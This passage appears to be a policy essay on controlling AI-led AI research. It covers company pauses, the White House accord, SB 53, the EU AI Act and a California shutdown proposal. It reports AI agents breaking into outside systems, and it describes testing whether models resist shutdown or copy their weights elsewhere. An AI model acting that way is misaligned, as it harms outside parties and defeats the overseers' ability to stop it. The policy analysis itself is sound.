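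OpenAI's obligation to halt is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy, but it applies much later. A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be far from the fivefold speed-up that triggers OpenAI's obligation. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and began releasing it two days later, with the most powerful functions restricted to a small group.

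### Pauses and pledges

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares models for release, and a delay to its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause of all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that work would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can survive a brief pause, but weaker evidence that it would stop for long, because each company decided for itself when to start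 again.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed more lasting measures: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best-documented case of outside access since the essay appeared, although METR had begun it a month earlier. Anthropic could refuse requests and redact the results. An embedded evaluator would need continuing access and the freedom to report problems.

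There has been less progress on an agreed pace. Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that OpenAI published figures for how its models' perplexity had improved, asked rivals to do the same, and proposed using these figures to measure pace. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The figures would be comparable only if companies tested their models on the same text. The measure would also miss much of the progress from later training, including the reinforcement learning that makes agents better at long tasks.

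On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. None of its three main commitments limits how much research a company hands over to AI.

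### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in that use. This matters because the models that do AI research may not have been released to the public.

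But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law and gives nobody the power to stop a project. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says companies must report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which could leave out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) puts the fine at only $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $65 billion earns in about eight minutes.

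Illinois and New York have similar laws. The Illinois law also provides for outside audits, which could reveal problems that a company had not noticed or reported. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. California has passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to create a supply of auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes them as setting up independent verification organisations and a state register.

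The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or nearly $2 billion for the same company. However, the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has much less control over a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

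The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants, but lawmakers have delayed these until December 2027. An agent like Mona, which hired staff for the café in Stockholm, will not have to meet them before then.

### California's proposed shutdown power

In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that would close several of these gaps. California's Government Operations Agency wrote them with the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. They have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

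Companies would have to prepare and test ways to shut down their models. These would include stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud providers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would also have to test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy its weights elsewhere, Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

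The state could order a shutdown if a catastrophe was imminent and the developer was not already acting. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

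The state can use this power only if somebody knows which model to stop. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents. The proposal would shorten the deadline for most incident reports to 48 hours and require companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. This would help only when a company has noticed the incident. According to Al Bayan, the report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

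The proposal would also require companies to report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share they use for AI research done by AI, and would let California cap that share. Wiblin warns that companies might relabel research as something else. A cap on the share would also allow more AI-led research as companies bought more chips. Under a 20% cap, a company with one million accelerators could use 200,000 for this research. If it tripled its stock, as leading companies have roughly been doing each year, it could use 600,000. A limit on the total compute used for AI-led research would be stricter.

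Independent evaluators would check most of this. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that evaluators face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The report therefore suggests the state could assign evaluators itself. Wiblin notes that there are too few qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to act when he takes office in January. Wiblin points out that Becerra's statement mentioned the shutdown power but not the cap on AI-led research. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. The legislature could act faster with a two-thirds vote or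 in a special session, but companies might still challenge the law on grounds of free speech, due process or California's limited authority over other states.

| Measure | Binding? | What it covers | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | No | Internal use and released models | Anthropic says it has crossed its own, with its response still unclear |
| Training pauses | No | Training and internal use | Yes, for weeks at a time |
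| Embedded evaluators | No | Internal development | Only in part, through METR's assessment |
| White House accord | No | Company controls and audits | Too recent to judge |
| SB 53 | Yes | Internal use and released models | The 2026 break-ins exposed gaps in its reporting rules |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Models on the EU market | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California's November proposal | Not law | Internal use, released models and deployed agents | No |

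### Competition, China and lost benefits

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. This is a good reason not to rely on voluntary pledges, but a much weaker reason to oppose laws that apply to every company. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it made disclosure compulsory for its competitors too. Wiblin argues that companies could not avoid California's rules by leaving the state, because they can't move all their researchers within months and the rules could also cover firms based elsewhere that do business there.

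American state and federal laws do not bind Chinese developers. Trump has cited competition with China as a reason to speed up AI development and discourage state regulation. If American companies were six months ahead, a law that halved their pace for a year would erase their lead, because they would make six months of progress while Chinese companies made 12.

The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies depended on copying American advances, because slower American progress would then slow them too. Better security against theft, which Christiano wants, would help for the same reason. China may also impose its own limits. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Dan Wang expects the Chinese government to crack down on AI. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but neither has accepted a limit that the other could verify.

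Slower research would also delay useful inventions. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that the abilities that make AI dangerous in chemistry and biology could also produce new materials and medicines. When Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, he similarly warned that it could curtail innovation while giving the public "a false sense of security" (PYMNTS, *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*). Ball does support embedded evaluators, audits and disclosure of incidents.

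Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If faster research would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by six months would lead to about 500,000 more deaths. That is the same expected number of deaths as a one-in-16,000 chance of losing everyone alive today. Anyone who takes Christiano's estimates seriously would accept the delay if it reduced the risk even slightly. But a delay could increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.
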